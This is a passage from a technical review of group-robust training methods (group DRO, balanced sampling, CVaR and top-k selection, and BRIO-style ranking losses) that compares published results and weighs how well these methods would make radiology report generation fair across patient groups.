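Regularisation, meaning any technique that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, restored the conflict between groups. One form adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ for large parameters. When Sagawa and colleagues raised $\lambda$ ten-thousandfold on Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group test accuracy rose to 84.6 per cent. When they raised it a thousandfold on CelebA, accuracy rose to 86.7 per cent. Another form, early stopping, ends training before the model has memorised the data. Only early stopping helped on MultiNLI, the language task, where group DRO reached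 a worst-group accuracy of 77.7 per cent, compared with 66.0 per cent for average-loss training.

Regularisation alone lowered accuracy on the worst groups. With the strong penalty, average-loss training scored only 21.3 per cent on the worst Waterbirds group and 37.8 per cent on the worst CelebA group. When a model can't fit all the data, training on the average loss sacrifices accuracy on the small groups.

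Text generation is less exposed to this problem, because a radiologist could word the same findings in many ways, so a report model's loss normally stays well above zero. Sagawa and colleagues similarly note that trade-offs between groups arise naturally in generative models. Still, many passes over a small fine-tuning set could let a model memorise its rarest group first. Judged by training loss, that group would then seem to need no more help, so developers should also track each group's loss on held-out cases.

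### Plain balancing as a rival

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether group DRO's moving weights were necessary at all. They compared it with balanced sampling, which draws every group equally often, and with subsampling, which discards data until every group is as small as the smallest. They tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and dataset, with five runs of each, and added CivilComments, a benchmark for detecting toxic comments. Both teams' worst-group accuracies are below, in per cent:

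| Benchmark | Team | Average loss | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Waterbirds | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | Sagawa and colleagues | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| CelebA | Idrissi and colleagues | 79.7 | 84.3 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | Sagawa and colleagues | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |
| MultiNLI | Idrissi and colleagues | 67.6 | 69.6 | 78.0 |
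| CivilComments | Idrissi and colleagues | 61.3 | 72.0 | 69.9 |

Much of group DRO's original advantage seems to have come from a weak baseline. On CelebA, its lead over average-loss training shrank from 41 points to 7, mostly because average-loss training did far better in the second study. Idrissi and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size for each method, which probably explains the improvement. Across all four benchmarks, group DRO averaged 80.5 per cent and subsampling 78.8, but when MultiNLI is excluded, subsampling was slightly ahead, at 82.2 against 81.3.

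MultiNLI is an exception, as both teams found. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too blunt for it, because the negation words that create the shortcut appear in few examples. The smallest of the six groups has 1,521 sentence pairs, so subsampling every group to that size keeps 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, about four per cent. Group DRO can correct a mild shortcut without discarding most of the data.

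Subsampling has practical advantages where enough data remains. Each pass over the data took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO, and subsampling depended less on regularisation. Without early stopping or a strong penalty, it lost 1.5 points of worst-group accuracy, while group DRO lost 10.3. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical explanation of why subsampling helps a simple type of classifier whose boundary depends on the most extreme examples. When extreme values are fairly common, a larger group contains more of them and pulls the boundary in its direction. For X-ray reports, though, equalising the numbers of Black and White patients would mean discarding about 45,000 of the 64,783 cases from White patients, a serious loss when so many findings are rare.

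Group labels mattered most for choosing among trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues chose without group labels, picking the model with the best average accuracy on held-out data, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A hospital that can label only some of its cases by group should therefore probably label the held-out ones first.

Balancing can also fail. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the classes (the possible answers) rather than the groups. On CelebA and CivilComments, sampling the rarer class more often and giving it more weight in the loss each made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training, apparently because the model overfitted the few examples it saw repeatedly. Discarding data from the larger class avoided the collapse but did harm on Waterbirds, where it removed many of the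 already scarce pictures of landbirds on water. Discarding only some of the larger class and then sampling the classes equally worked best on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Larger models generally improved worst-group accuracy, but only with suitable balancing.

Group DRO usually combines balanced batches with group weights that change during training, so its gains could come from either. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) separated the two in a filter that detects harmful requests to an image generator. The 12 groups were the harmful and harmless prompts in each of six varieties of English. When 99.5 per cent of the training prompts were in Standard American English, worst-group accuracy was 84.6 per cent with average-loss training, 90.8 per cent with balanced batches, and 91.5 per cent with balanced batches and the worst-group loss.

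Kim and colleagues credit most of the gain to balancing. But the standard deviation across their ten runs was 17 to 20 points, which gives each average a standard error of about 5 or 6, so even the gain from balancing could be chance. At that ratio the training set contained only about 21 dialect prompts, or two per group, so the outcome must have depended heavily on which ones they were. With at least one per cent dialect prompts, all three methods scored above 99 per cent.

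Results for larger language models are mixed. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), group DRO improved a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at assigning codes and sub-codes to text. On three smaller Llama models, it lowered F1 by an average of 1.9 points for codes and 1.6 for sub-codes compared with ordinary fine-tuning. *STaR-DRO* attributes these declines to noisy batches and the small weights that group DRO leaves on easy groups, and proposes smoothing the losses and concentrating the weights. That explanation supports the paper's own method, and the evidence that model size explains the difference includes only one model of the largest size.

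Group DRO also had disappointing results in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). On one synthetic image dataset, it corrected about half of the minority examples that the original model had misclassified, but reduced accuracy on the majority groups. Balanced sampling is the natural baseline for any new group-weighting method, because a comparison with average-loss training alone can't show that the changing weights caused any improvement.

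### Groups with a harder task

Group DRO can put too much weight on a group whose loss cannot be reduced as far as other groups' losses, as it did in the experiment with flipped labels. If no model could get group A's loss below 0.6 or group B's below 1.5, B would remain the worst group even when the model did almost as well on it as possible, and B's weight would keep growing. The objective would be the same whether A's loss were 0.6 or 1.5, so minimising it would not favour the lower loss.

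Comparing groups by excess loss avoids this. The lowest achievable loss $L_g^*$ serves as an offset, and the objective becomes:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q \in \Delta} \sum_g q_g \left(L_g(\theta) - L_g^*\right)$$

The only change to the algorithm is that the exponential becomes $\exp(\eta_q (L_g - L_g^*))$. A's excess loss is now 0.4 and B's is 0.1, so with a step size of 0.5, equal starting weights move to 0.54 for A and 0.46 for B. The offset has reversed the direction of the correction. It would have no effect under average-loss training, because subtracting constants from a fixed weighted sum doesn't change its gradient.

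*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) calls this difference "regret" and measures it against the best possible predictor of any type. In *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024), a regret-based method reduced group regret on CelebA more than group DRO did when some groups had noisier data than others, but did slightly worse than group DRO without the unequal noise. Offsets thus seem to help when noise differs between groups, which is the situation they are meant for.

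Medical results from Konti and colleagues' excess-loss method (2026) follow the same pattern. They predicted cardiovascular disease in 17,005 American adults, grouped by which parts of a health survey they had completed. The three groups had similar achievable losses, and plain group DRO, using only the information available for everyone, had a lower worst-group loss than the new method (0.523 against 0.548). The researchers then gave each group different information, so that the achievable losses were further apart. Their method then had a lower worst-group loss than REMIND, which targets the worst raw loss (0.590 against 0.622). The two methods also use different network designs, so the offset may not explain the whole difference.

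How well offsets work depends on the accuracy of the estimates behind them. An error that is equal for every group cancels out when the algorithm normalises the weights, but unequal errors shift weight to the wrong group. Konti and colleagues met this problem in heart-disease data from four hospitals. For the Swiss hospital, which had 123 patients, the safety margin for sampling error cut the estimated achievable loss from 0.237 to 0.027. The hospital therefore appeared to have much more room for improvement than it probably did. When the hospitals shared no features, the method's worst excess loss was 0.219, compared with 0.178 to 0.201 for the competing methods. The researchers consider the unreliable estimates a likely reason for the higher loss.

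An offset can also raise a group's loss to allow for overfitting. Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant tuned by the developer. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.22 to group A's loss and 0.45 to group B's. On Waterbirds, accuracy dropped between training and test data by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent. Doubling $C$ to 4 overcompensated, and the small groups gained at the expense of the large ones. For a small group with a hard task, one kind of offset lowers the loss and the other raises it, so a developer would need held-out data to find the right balance.

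### RobustDebias

In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) applied these ideas to stereotypes in language models. They fine-tuned four BERT-family models (BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ALBERT), which predict hidden words from the text on both sides. The training sentences came from HolisticBias, a collection of templates that combine descriptions with nouns for people. In a sentence about middle-aged dads, for example, the model had to fill in "dads".

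The groups here are the topics that sentences mention. The smallest dataset has 53,215 sentences about gender, 40,737 about race and 63,124 about religion. A sentence about a woman and one about a man both belong to the gender group, so giving that group more weight does not directly make the model serve women and men equally well. The experiment therefore tests for stereotyping rather than unequal quality of service.

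The RobustDebias method forms its own groups in two stages. First, an autoencoder (a small network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it) sorts the model's representations of sentences into six latent groups. Its reconstruction loss gives more weight to sentences on rarer topics, so that those topics influence how the groups form. The fine-tuning loss then uses the six highest losses in each latent group. A batch has 32 sentences, or about five per group on average, so "the six highest" must often mean the whole group. The next step is also unclear, because the paper states that the calculation follows an earlier method that trains only on the group with the worst result, but then describes an average over groups.

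The main test, StereoSet, produces two scores. The language score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful completion to a nonsensical one. The stereotype score is the percentage in which it prefers a stereotypical completion to an anti-stereotypical one, with 50 as the ideal. The combined score is the language score multiplied by the stereotype score's distance from 0 or 100, whichever is nearer, and divided by 50. For BERT on the three-topic dataset, the results were:

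| Training rule | What it emphasises | Stereotype score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | All sentences equally | 59.15 | 68.44 |
| "Group" | Topics, by a weighted average | 59.75 | 68.17 |
| Topic CVaR | High losses within automatically detected topics | 58.61 | 70.47 |
| Top-k | The six highest losses in the batch | 65.91 | 56.81 |
| Top-k within groups | The topic whose six highest losses are worst | 55.65 | 77.94 |
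| Top-k with autoencoder | The same, with latent groups | 53.32 | 80.05 |
| RobustDebias | Latent groups that take account of rare topics | 52.25 | 81.51 |

RobustDebias had the best combined score for all four models on all three datasets, including two that added three further topics. The unmodified autoencoder method already achieves most of this advantage over average-loss training. RobustDebias beat that method by only 0.2 to 1.5 points on the three-topic data, but by 1.9 to 4.1 points on the largest dataset, where gender, race and religion were minority topics. Its results on two other stereotype tests were good but less uniform. On CrowS-Pairs, for instance, where the ideal score is 50, BERT's race score was 56.67 with RobustDebias and 54.23 with the unmodified autoencoder method.

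The main comparison leaves out the models' scores before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether RobustDebias removed existing stereotypes or only added fewer new ones. The number of runs is also unclear, because the main text describes a single fine-tuning run for each method, while the appendix mentions averages over five random seeds. The results include no measure of variation, which makes leads of a point or two hard to interpret.

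The "Group" rule, which Gandhi and colleagues present as group DRO, raises a more serious doubt. The formula in the paper is

$$L_{\text{batch}} = \sum_g \frac{b_g}{b} L_g$$

where $b_g$ is the number of sentences from group $g$ in a batch of $b$. If $L_g$ is the group's mean loss in that batch, multiplying it by $b_g$ gives the sum of the group's losses. Adding these sums and dividing by $b$ gives the mean loss over the whole batch, which is average-loss training. The formula weights groups by their frequency, and nothing in it shifts weight towards groups that do badly.

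On BERT, the two rules scored almost the same, as this derivation predicts. On RoBERTa, "Group" scored 73.65 and average-loss training scored 62.15. The printed formula may be a mistake, and the software may have used the real group DRO update, since the appendix mentions the original method's default settings. If the formula is correct, two equivalent training rules differed by 11.5 points, and random variation of that size would be much larger than RobustDebias's lead over the next-best method.

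## Selecting hard cases when group labels are not used

Developers often lack the demographic labels that group weighting needs for every training example. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of US lending, where creditors generally may not ask applicants about race, religion or sex. Hard-case selection works without these labels because it needs only the loss on each case.

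### Averaging the worst losses

Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, defined the standard objective of this kind. Sort the losses of $n$ examples from largest to smallest, so that $\ell_{[1]}$ is the worst. The average top-$k$ loss is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell_{[i]}$$

With $k = n$ this is average-loss training, and with $k = 1$ only the example with the highest loss counts. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. When $\alpha n$ is a whole number $k$, CVaR equals the mean of the $k$ largest losses.

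CVaR is also the maximum of a weighted sum of losses, like the objective of group DRO. Each case can receive a weight of at most $1/(\alpha n)$ and the weights add up to one, so the sum is largest when the worst $\alpha n$ cases share all the weight. The weight can move to any set of cases regardless of group, whereas in group DRO it can move only between labelled groups.

Training doesn't require sorting the whole dataset at every step. Fan and colleagues use an equivalent formula with a threshold $\lambda$:

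$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\left\{\lambda + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\ \ell_i - \lambda)\right\}$$

The best threshold $\lambda$ is the $k$-th largest loss. The algorithm draws one random example at a time. If the example's loss is above the current threshold, the algorithm trains on it and raises the threshold. Otherwise, it leaves the model unchanged and lowers the threshold slightly. The threshold settles where about $k$ in every $n$ examples have a loss above it.

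### A guarantee for every large enough group

CVaR is at least as high as the mean loss of every group that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ or more of the data, meaning every group with at least $k = \alpha n$ members.

1. Take the group's $k$ members with the highest losses. Their mean is at least the mean of the whole group, because dropping a group's lowest losses cannot reduce its average.
2. Now take the $k$ highest losses in the entire dataset. No set of $k$ cases has a higher mean, so this mean is at least as high as the one in step 1.
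3. The mean in step 2 is the CVaR, so the group's mean loss cannot exceed it.

In the running example, group B has 20 of the 100 cases and a mean loss of 1.6. The 20 cases with the highest losses must therefore average at least 1.6. If training lowers that average to 1.2, no group of 20 or more cases can have a mean training loss above 1.2. This limit applies to men, older patients, Black women and groups that nobody thought to define, provided each group has at least 20 cases.

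The guarantee leaves fewer cases to train on when the group is small. To cover a group with 4 per cent of the data, $\alpha$ can be at most 0.04, so 96 per cent of the cases have no influence at each stage of training. In the X-ray training set of 102,238 cases, only about 4,090 would have any influence. A batch would need 25 cases to include one of these on average.

Such a small fraction also makes the method sensitive to noise. For yes-or-no classification with common losses, Fan and colleagues prove that the fraction must be at least as large as the error rate of the best possible classifier. Otherwise the objective can favour the wrong answer for some inputs, even with unlimited data. If a tenth of the answers are inherently unpredictable, 4 per cent is too small. The theorem does not cover text generation, but there too, cases that no model could get right may fill the whole selected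 fraction.

### When hard cases come from the badly served group

The guarantee limits how high a group's loss can be. It doesn't ensure that the group's cases receive any training. The following invented figures show two ways in which group A could have a mean loss of 1.0 and group B a mean of 1.6:

| | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases in A | 8, with a loss of 3.0 | 14, with a loss of 3.0 |
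| Other cases in A | 72, averaging 0.78 | 66, averaging 0.58 |
| Hard cases in B | 6, with a loss of 3.0 | None |
| Other cases in B | 14, averaging 1.0 | 20, with a loss of 1.6 |
| B's share of the worst 14 cases | 43% | 0% |

In the favourable situation, training on the worst 14 cases raises B's share from 20 to 43 per cent, much as group weighting would. In the unfavourable situation, B's patients all get slightly poor results, while A has 14 badly written reference reports, so only A's cases are selected. The group averages and the CVaR (3.0) are the same in both columns, so a developer who saw only those numbers could not tell the two situations apart.

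Training could even harm B in the unfavourable case. If the selected losses fell from 3.0 to 2.5 while B's rose from 1.6 to 2.0, the objective would improve and the guarantee would still hold, since 2.0 is below 2.5. B's cases would be selected only once A's worst losses fell to B's level, which might never happen if the references are wrong and the model can't memorise them.

Selection therefore helps a group when a larger share of its cases is hard than of the other group's. In the favourable case, 30 per cent of B's cases are hard, compared with 10 per cent of A's, so selection triples B's odds of appearing from 20:80 to 60:80. A group with a higher average loss often has a larger share of hard cases, but not always.

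If the gap in average loss between two groups is modest, selecting the highest-loss cases only modestly over-represents the worse-served group. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed losses with the same spread, and their means differ by 0.2 standard deviations. The worse-served group would make up about 56 per cent of the worst quarter of all cases. Most of the selected cases would be there because they are individually difficult, rather than because of the gap between the groups.

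### Attempts to keep outliers out

Early work on fairness without labels accepted this weakness in exchange for generality. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies services that retrain on their own users' data. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a minority accent, some of them leave, the next training set contains fewer of them, and the service gets even worse for those who remain. The paper's objective ignores losses below a threshold and squares the amount by which other losses exceed it, so the highest losses count most. It bounds the loss of every group above a chosen minimum size. The bound is tight when everyone in a group has the same loss, and loose when a well-served group has a few very high losses, as in the unfavourable case above.

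Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on an autocomplete system for tweets by having 1,000 online workers copy tweets in African-American or Standard American English. For African-American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. These results come from simulations based on the workers' survey answers, and the experiment assigned workers to a dialect instead of recruiting its speakers. Hashimoto and colleagues considered the approach unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, because the cases with high losses may not match the groups known to suffer from discrimination.

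*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) soon gave a clear example of CVaR failing in language modelling. Models were trained on mixtures of restaurant reviews and news, then tested on reviews alone. Performance was measured by perplexity, the exponential of the mean cross-entropy per token (lower is better). A model trained only on reviews scored 32, and one trained on 10 per cent reviews and 90 per cent news scored 43. Applying CVaR to individual sentences with $\alpha = 0.2$ pushed perplexity above 80 for every mixture. The worst fifth of sentences could consist entirely of garbled text, and learning to predict it makes a model worse at predicting other text.

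Their alternative, topic CVaR, first sorts the sentences into ten topics by the words they contain and then selects the worst topics. A garbled sentence then affects training only through its topic's average loss. The method also subtracts an estimate of the lowest achievable loss for each topic, the same excess-loss correction that Konti and colleagues later used for patients. Without this correction, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews. With both changes, perplexity on reviews was 5.5 points lower than with average-loss training on the mixture with 10 per cent reviews. Small values of $\alpha$ still made training unstable, so they kept $\alpha$ at 0.2 or above and gave every topic at least a tenth of its ordinary weight.

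Lahoti and colleagues dealt with outliers by training a second model to predict, from an example's input and correct answer, where the main model's losses are high. Training then gives those regions more weight. The second model was a simple linear one, which cannot single out an isolated bad example but can identify a kind of example that often goes wrong. If race or sex is related to the other information in the data, such a region may overlap with a demographic group. The approach was tested by the AUC of the worst-served group on three standard datasets:

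| Dataset | Average loss | Hashimoto and colleagues' method | Lahoti and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Law school | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| Reoffending | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

The middle column shows the older method with its better tuning, and it still did much worse than average-loss training on two datasets. The newer method gained about a point on the first two datasets and lost 1.6 points on the third. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that noisy labels in the reoffending data caused this loss, and they found race much harder to predict from the other information in that data.

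In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) select the hard cases before training the final model. They train an ordinary model for a limited time, list the training examples it misclassifies, and train a second model on a dataset that repeats those examples several times. The other examples each appear once, so every example keeps some influence. The time limit matters because a model that had memorised the training data would misclassify none of it.

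On the three benchmarks that Sagawa and colleagues used and on CivilComments, this method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over average-loss training. That closed 75 per cent of the gap to group DRO and clearly beat CVaR, but average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The method still needed group labels on a small validation set to decide how long to train the first model and how often to repeat the examples it got wrong. For text generation, a developer would also need a new definition of a mistake, since a report is seldom entirely right or wrong.

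More recent evidence on language models is mixed. The plain top-$k$ rule that Gandhi and colleagues tested brought the StereoSet stereotype score closer to the ideal of 50 than average-loss training did in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. On the three-topic data, for instance, RoBERTa's score improved from 65.13 to 57.62. The other two combinations both used BERT, whose score worsened on the three-topic data and on one other dataset.

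Adding topic labels to the top-$k$ rule improved the combined score in 7 of the 12 combinations, so the labels often helped but were far from essential. The experiments measured stereotyping, so they provide little evidence on whether top-$k$ selection narrows accuracy gaps between patient groups.

### The cross-entropy rule for medical text

The method of Chen and colleagues begins with a rule of this kind. For each batch $B$, the program calculates the cross-entropy of every case, keeps the $\gamma$ cases with the highest loss and updates the model on those alone:

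$$S = \{\, i \in B : \ell_i \ge \ell_{[\gamma]} \,\}$$

Here $S$ is the set of selected cases, $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy of case $i$, and $\ell_{[\gamma]}$ is the $\gamma$-th highest cross-entropy in the batch.

The formula contains no group labels, group sizes or group averages, so it selects hard cases, although Chen and colleagues write that their algorithm "selectively optimizes those underperformed groups". Whether the hard cases come mainly from an underperforming group depends on the data, as in the favourable and unfavourable examples. A group that scores badly on CheXpert but has a low cross-entropy would probably lose influence.

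The main text of the preprint gives no value for $\gamma$, although the strength of the method depends on it. BART trained on batches of 8 cases, so keeping one case would mean training on the worst eighth of each batch, while keeping seven would be close to ordinary training. The table below shows the effect if 14 per cent of cases are hard, as in the invented example, and batches form at random:

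| Cases kept from a batch of 8 | Fraction kept | Hard cases among those kept | Hard cases if the same fraction came from the whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 70% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 51% | 56% |
| 4 | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| 8 | 100% | 14% | 14% |

A strict selection rule is least effective with small batches. About 30 per cent of batches of 8 contain no hard case, so a rule that keeps one case per batch keeps an ordinary one. Another 31 per cent contain two or more hard cases, and the rule discards all but one of them. Llama 2 was trained with batches of 16 per processor. Keeping two cases from each batch of 16 would select the same fraction, but it would raise the share of selected cases that are hard from 70 to 79 per cent.

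BART's training also combined the gradients from four batches before each update. This makes the update steadier but doesn't improve the selection if the program has already chosen cases within each batch of 8. Fan and colleagues' moving threshold would avoid this problem because it carries over from batch to batch, so an easy batch can contribute no cases.

Selection within batches also breaks the guarantee for large groups. Suppose one group has 12.5 per cent of the data and a loss of 2, and everyone else has a loss of 1. Over the whole dataset, the worst eighth has a mean loss of 2, which matches the group's loss. But a random batch of 8 has a 34 per cent chance of containing nobody from that group, so the highest loss in a batch averages only 1.66. A developer who treated this figure as an upper limit would underestimate the group's loss. On average, the batch figure is never higher than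 the full-dataset figure, because random batching can never give a case more weight than CVaR allows.

Even without this bias, some groups would be too small for the guarantee to cover. Black patients make up 19 per cent of the X-ray training data, so covering them would require keeping at most one case from each batch of 8. Black men make up roughly 10 per cent, which is less than one in 8, the smallest fraction that can be kept from a batch of that size.

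The formula also does not specify whether a case's cross-entropy is the sum or the mean over its tokens. With sums, a 90-token report with a mean loss of 1.0 would rank above a 50-token report with a mean loss of 1.6, because their totals are 90 and 80. Selection would then favour long reports, and so older patients, whose reports are slightly longer on average. With means, length alone gives no advantage, but a few unusual words can push a very short report to the top.

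Faulty references could do more damage. Lahoti and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping labels in the income data, with the older method set to cover groups of 20 per cent or more. It performed about as well as their own method until more than 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, then dropped sharply. This fits the idea that wrong labels do most harm once there are enough of them to fill the selected fraction. If that fraction were much smaller, far fewer errors would be enough to fill it.

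A reference report might, for example, compare the image with an earlier one that the model never receives. The model cannot learn to predict that comparison from the image it has, so the case's loss stays high and the rule keeps selecting it. If 5 per cent of references had faults like this and always produced the highest losses, about 34 per cent of batches of 8 would contain at least one. Keeping only the highest-loss case in each batch would then make about a third of the selected cases faulty, nearly seven times their share of the data. Keeping four would reduce that to about 10 per cent, but would also weaken the emphasis on hard cases worth learning.

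MIMIC-CXR includes patients' demographic data, so researchers could compare the sex, race and age of the patients this rule selects with those of the whole training set. If men were 49 per cent of the data and 60 per cent of the selected cases, the rule would be working partly as group selection. Researchers could also test the rule against keeping the same number of cases at random, since discarding cases shrinks the batch, which can affect training on its own.

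Cross-entropy also reflects clinical mistakes poorly. Suppose one word in a 60-token reference states whether the patient has fluid around the lungs, and the model gives that word a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.9. The loss on that token rises by 4.5, but the mean loss of the report rises by only 0.075. Unusual but harmless wording elsewhere in the report could easily raise the mean more. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second term to the rule, a ranking loss based on candidate reports of differing clinical quality.

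## Combining word-level accuracy with clinical correctness in one selection rule

A fluent summary can leave out an enlarged heart and still match most of the reference. In an invented example, the reference is "cardiomegaly with mild edema, no pleural effusion or pneumothorax", which reports an enlarged heart and some fluid in the lungs. A generated text that drops the first two words still matches seven of the nine, for a ROUGE-1 score of 78 per cent. The text "the heart is enlarged with slight edema; effusion and pneumothorax are absent" matches only four words, or 44 per cent. CheXpert recall ranks this second text higher because it contains both findings, while the first contains only one.

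Chen and colleagues found this fault in a real summary, and selection by cross-entropy alone can miss such cases. Their full rule therefore also checks whether the model scores better reports higher than worse ones.

### The ranking loss

The procedure has five steps:

1. Base models such as R2Gen write several candidate reports for each case in advance, ranging from good to poor.
2. The researchers sort these candidates from best to worst by their ROUGE and CheXpert scores, which compare each one with the radiologist's report.
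3. During training, the model calculates a probability for the reference and a score for every candidate.
4. A ranking loss penalises the model if a worse candidate scores above, or too close to, the next better one.
5. The program adds this ranking loss to the case's cross-entropy and keeps the $\gamma$ cases in the batch with the highest sums.

For $n$ candidates in order of quality, with model scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the ranking loss is

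$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \max(0,\ \Delta_i - s_i + s_{i+1})$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the margin by which candidate $i$ should beat the next one. The scores come from the model's own probabilities, so the loss has a gradient even though ROUGE and CheXpert do not.

Suppose the scores are average log-probabilities per token, the margin is 0.1, and three candidates, ranked from best to worst, score −1.0, −0.8 and −1.5. The second candidate scores higher than the first, so that pair adds 0.1 + 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.3 to the ranking loss. The second outscores the third by more than the margin, so that pair's value of 0.1 + 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.6 counts as zero, and the total loss is 0.3. If the first candidate mentions the enlarged heart and the second omits it, the ranking loss penalises the clinical failure that cross-entropy missed.

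The ranking loss can catch an error only if some candidates avoid it. If the base model overlooks an enlarged heart in every candidate, their order contains no information about it, and the loss could be zero even though the model never mentions the patient's main finding. A wide range of candidates makes this less likely, and adding the radiologist's report as the top candidate would guarantee at least one correct example.

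A wrong order can have trivial causes, although Chen and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model has not fully understood the case. Two identical candidates always get the same score, so a neighbouring pair of them adds a full margin to the penalty whatever the model does. The model can also easily misorder candidates of nearly equal quality, with no clinical consequence. A case with many similar candidates could therefore look harder than it is.

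### The debt to BRIO

The ranking loss closely resembles one that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *BRIO*, a method for summarising news articles, although the preprint by Chen and colleagues does not cite *BRIO*. When Liu and colleagues compared the best and worst of BART's own candidate summaries, as judged by ROUGE, BART gave the better one a higher probability only 54.8 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance. This is because ordinary training rewards the model for predicting the reference, with no comparison between imperfect texts. After training with the ranking loss, the model favoured the better summary 79.6 per cent of the time, and the ROUGE-1 score of its finished summaries rose from 44.29 to 47.78.

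BRIO compares every pair of candidates, and the required margin grows with the distance between their ranks. Chen and colleagues compare only neighbours. With a constant margin, both losses reach zero under the same condition: if each candidate beats the next by 0.1, the first automatically beats the third by 0.2. They differ in how they penalise mistakes. Here are two invented sets of scores for four candidates, best first:

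| Scores | Mistake | Neighbours only | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0, −1.1, −1.2, −0.9 | The worst candidate scores highest | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| −1.0, −1.1, −1.5, −1.2 | The two worst candidates change places | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Ranking the worst report first is clearly the more serious mistake, and only the all-pairs loss penalises it more heavily. The BRIO version looks better for choosing which patients need more training.

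Length could also affect which reports the rule favours. BRIO divides a candidate's total log-probability by a power of its length, but Chen and colleagues describe their score only as the model's "prediction score". If it were an undivided total, a 20-token candidate averaging −1.0 per token would score −20, and a 15-token candidate averaging −1.2 would score −18. The shorter text would rank higher even though its words are less probable on average. Reports that cover more findings are often longer, so the loss would regularly flag cases in which the best candidate was simply the most complete.

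BRIO applies its ranking loss to every training example. The medical method's new step is to use that loss to select cases. Chen and colleagues write that the model also learns to rank the candidates, which implies that training also lowers the ranking loss, but their printed formulas define only which cases the program keeps. If the loss is used for both training and selection, some of the benefit may come from learning to rank and would appear without selection.

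### One candidate order from two scores

ROUGE and CheXpert often rank candidates differently, and the preprint gives no rule for choosing between candidates when this happens. Suppose candidate X has a ROUGE score of 0.50 and a CheXpert F1 of 0.40, while candidate Y has 0.35 and 0.80. Sorting by ROUGE puts X first. Sorting by the average of the two scores, or by CheXpert with ROUGE as a tie-breaker, puts Y first. Averaging each candidate's two ranks gives a tie.

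The choice can determine whether a patient's case enters training. If the model scores X at −0.9 and Y at −1.2, the ranking loss is zero when X should rank first and 0.4 when Y should. Chen and colleagues have published their code as GenFair, and anyone reproducing the method would have to look there for the sorting rule.

In news summarisation, the choice of metric made little difference. The BRIO experiments sorted candidates either by ROUGE or by BERTScore, which compares word meanings using a language model's internal representations. Sorting by BERTScore gave a ROUGE-1 score of 47.53, 0.25 below the score from sorting by ROUGE. But those two metrics mostly agree, while ROUGE and CheXpert can give opposite results, as in the example of the enlarged heart.

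One alternative is to keep the criteria separate, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *ReFINE*, a model that grades radiology reports. They trained it on pairs of reports, with one margin for each criterion, such as false findings or omissions, and another for the total. The grader outputs a separate score for each criterion, so one report can score better than another on omissions and worse on severity. A report generator, however, gives each candidate only one probability. If ROUGE ranks X above Y and CheXpert ranks Y above X, the two ranking losses for that pair add up to at least $2\Delta$, whatever the model does. Patients whose candidates cause such conflicts would gain a permanent advantage in selection. Sorting by CheXpert first and using ROUGE only to break ties avoids this problem and gives priority to the findings.

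Chen and colleagues found in their baseline audit that the two metrics also favour different demographic groups. This conflict affects selection only indirectly, because sorting compares several reports on the same patient and never one patient with another. Sorting by ROUGE emphasises patients for whom the model's probabilities follow the wording poorly, while sorting by CheXpert emphasises those for whom they follow the findings poorly. Neither order ensures that the selected patients come from the group that scores lower on that metric.

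### How much a clinical error counts

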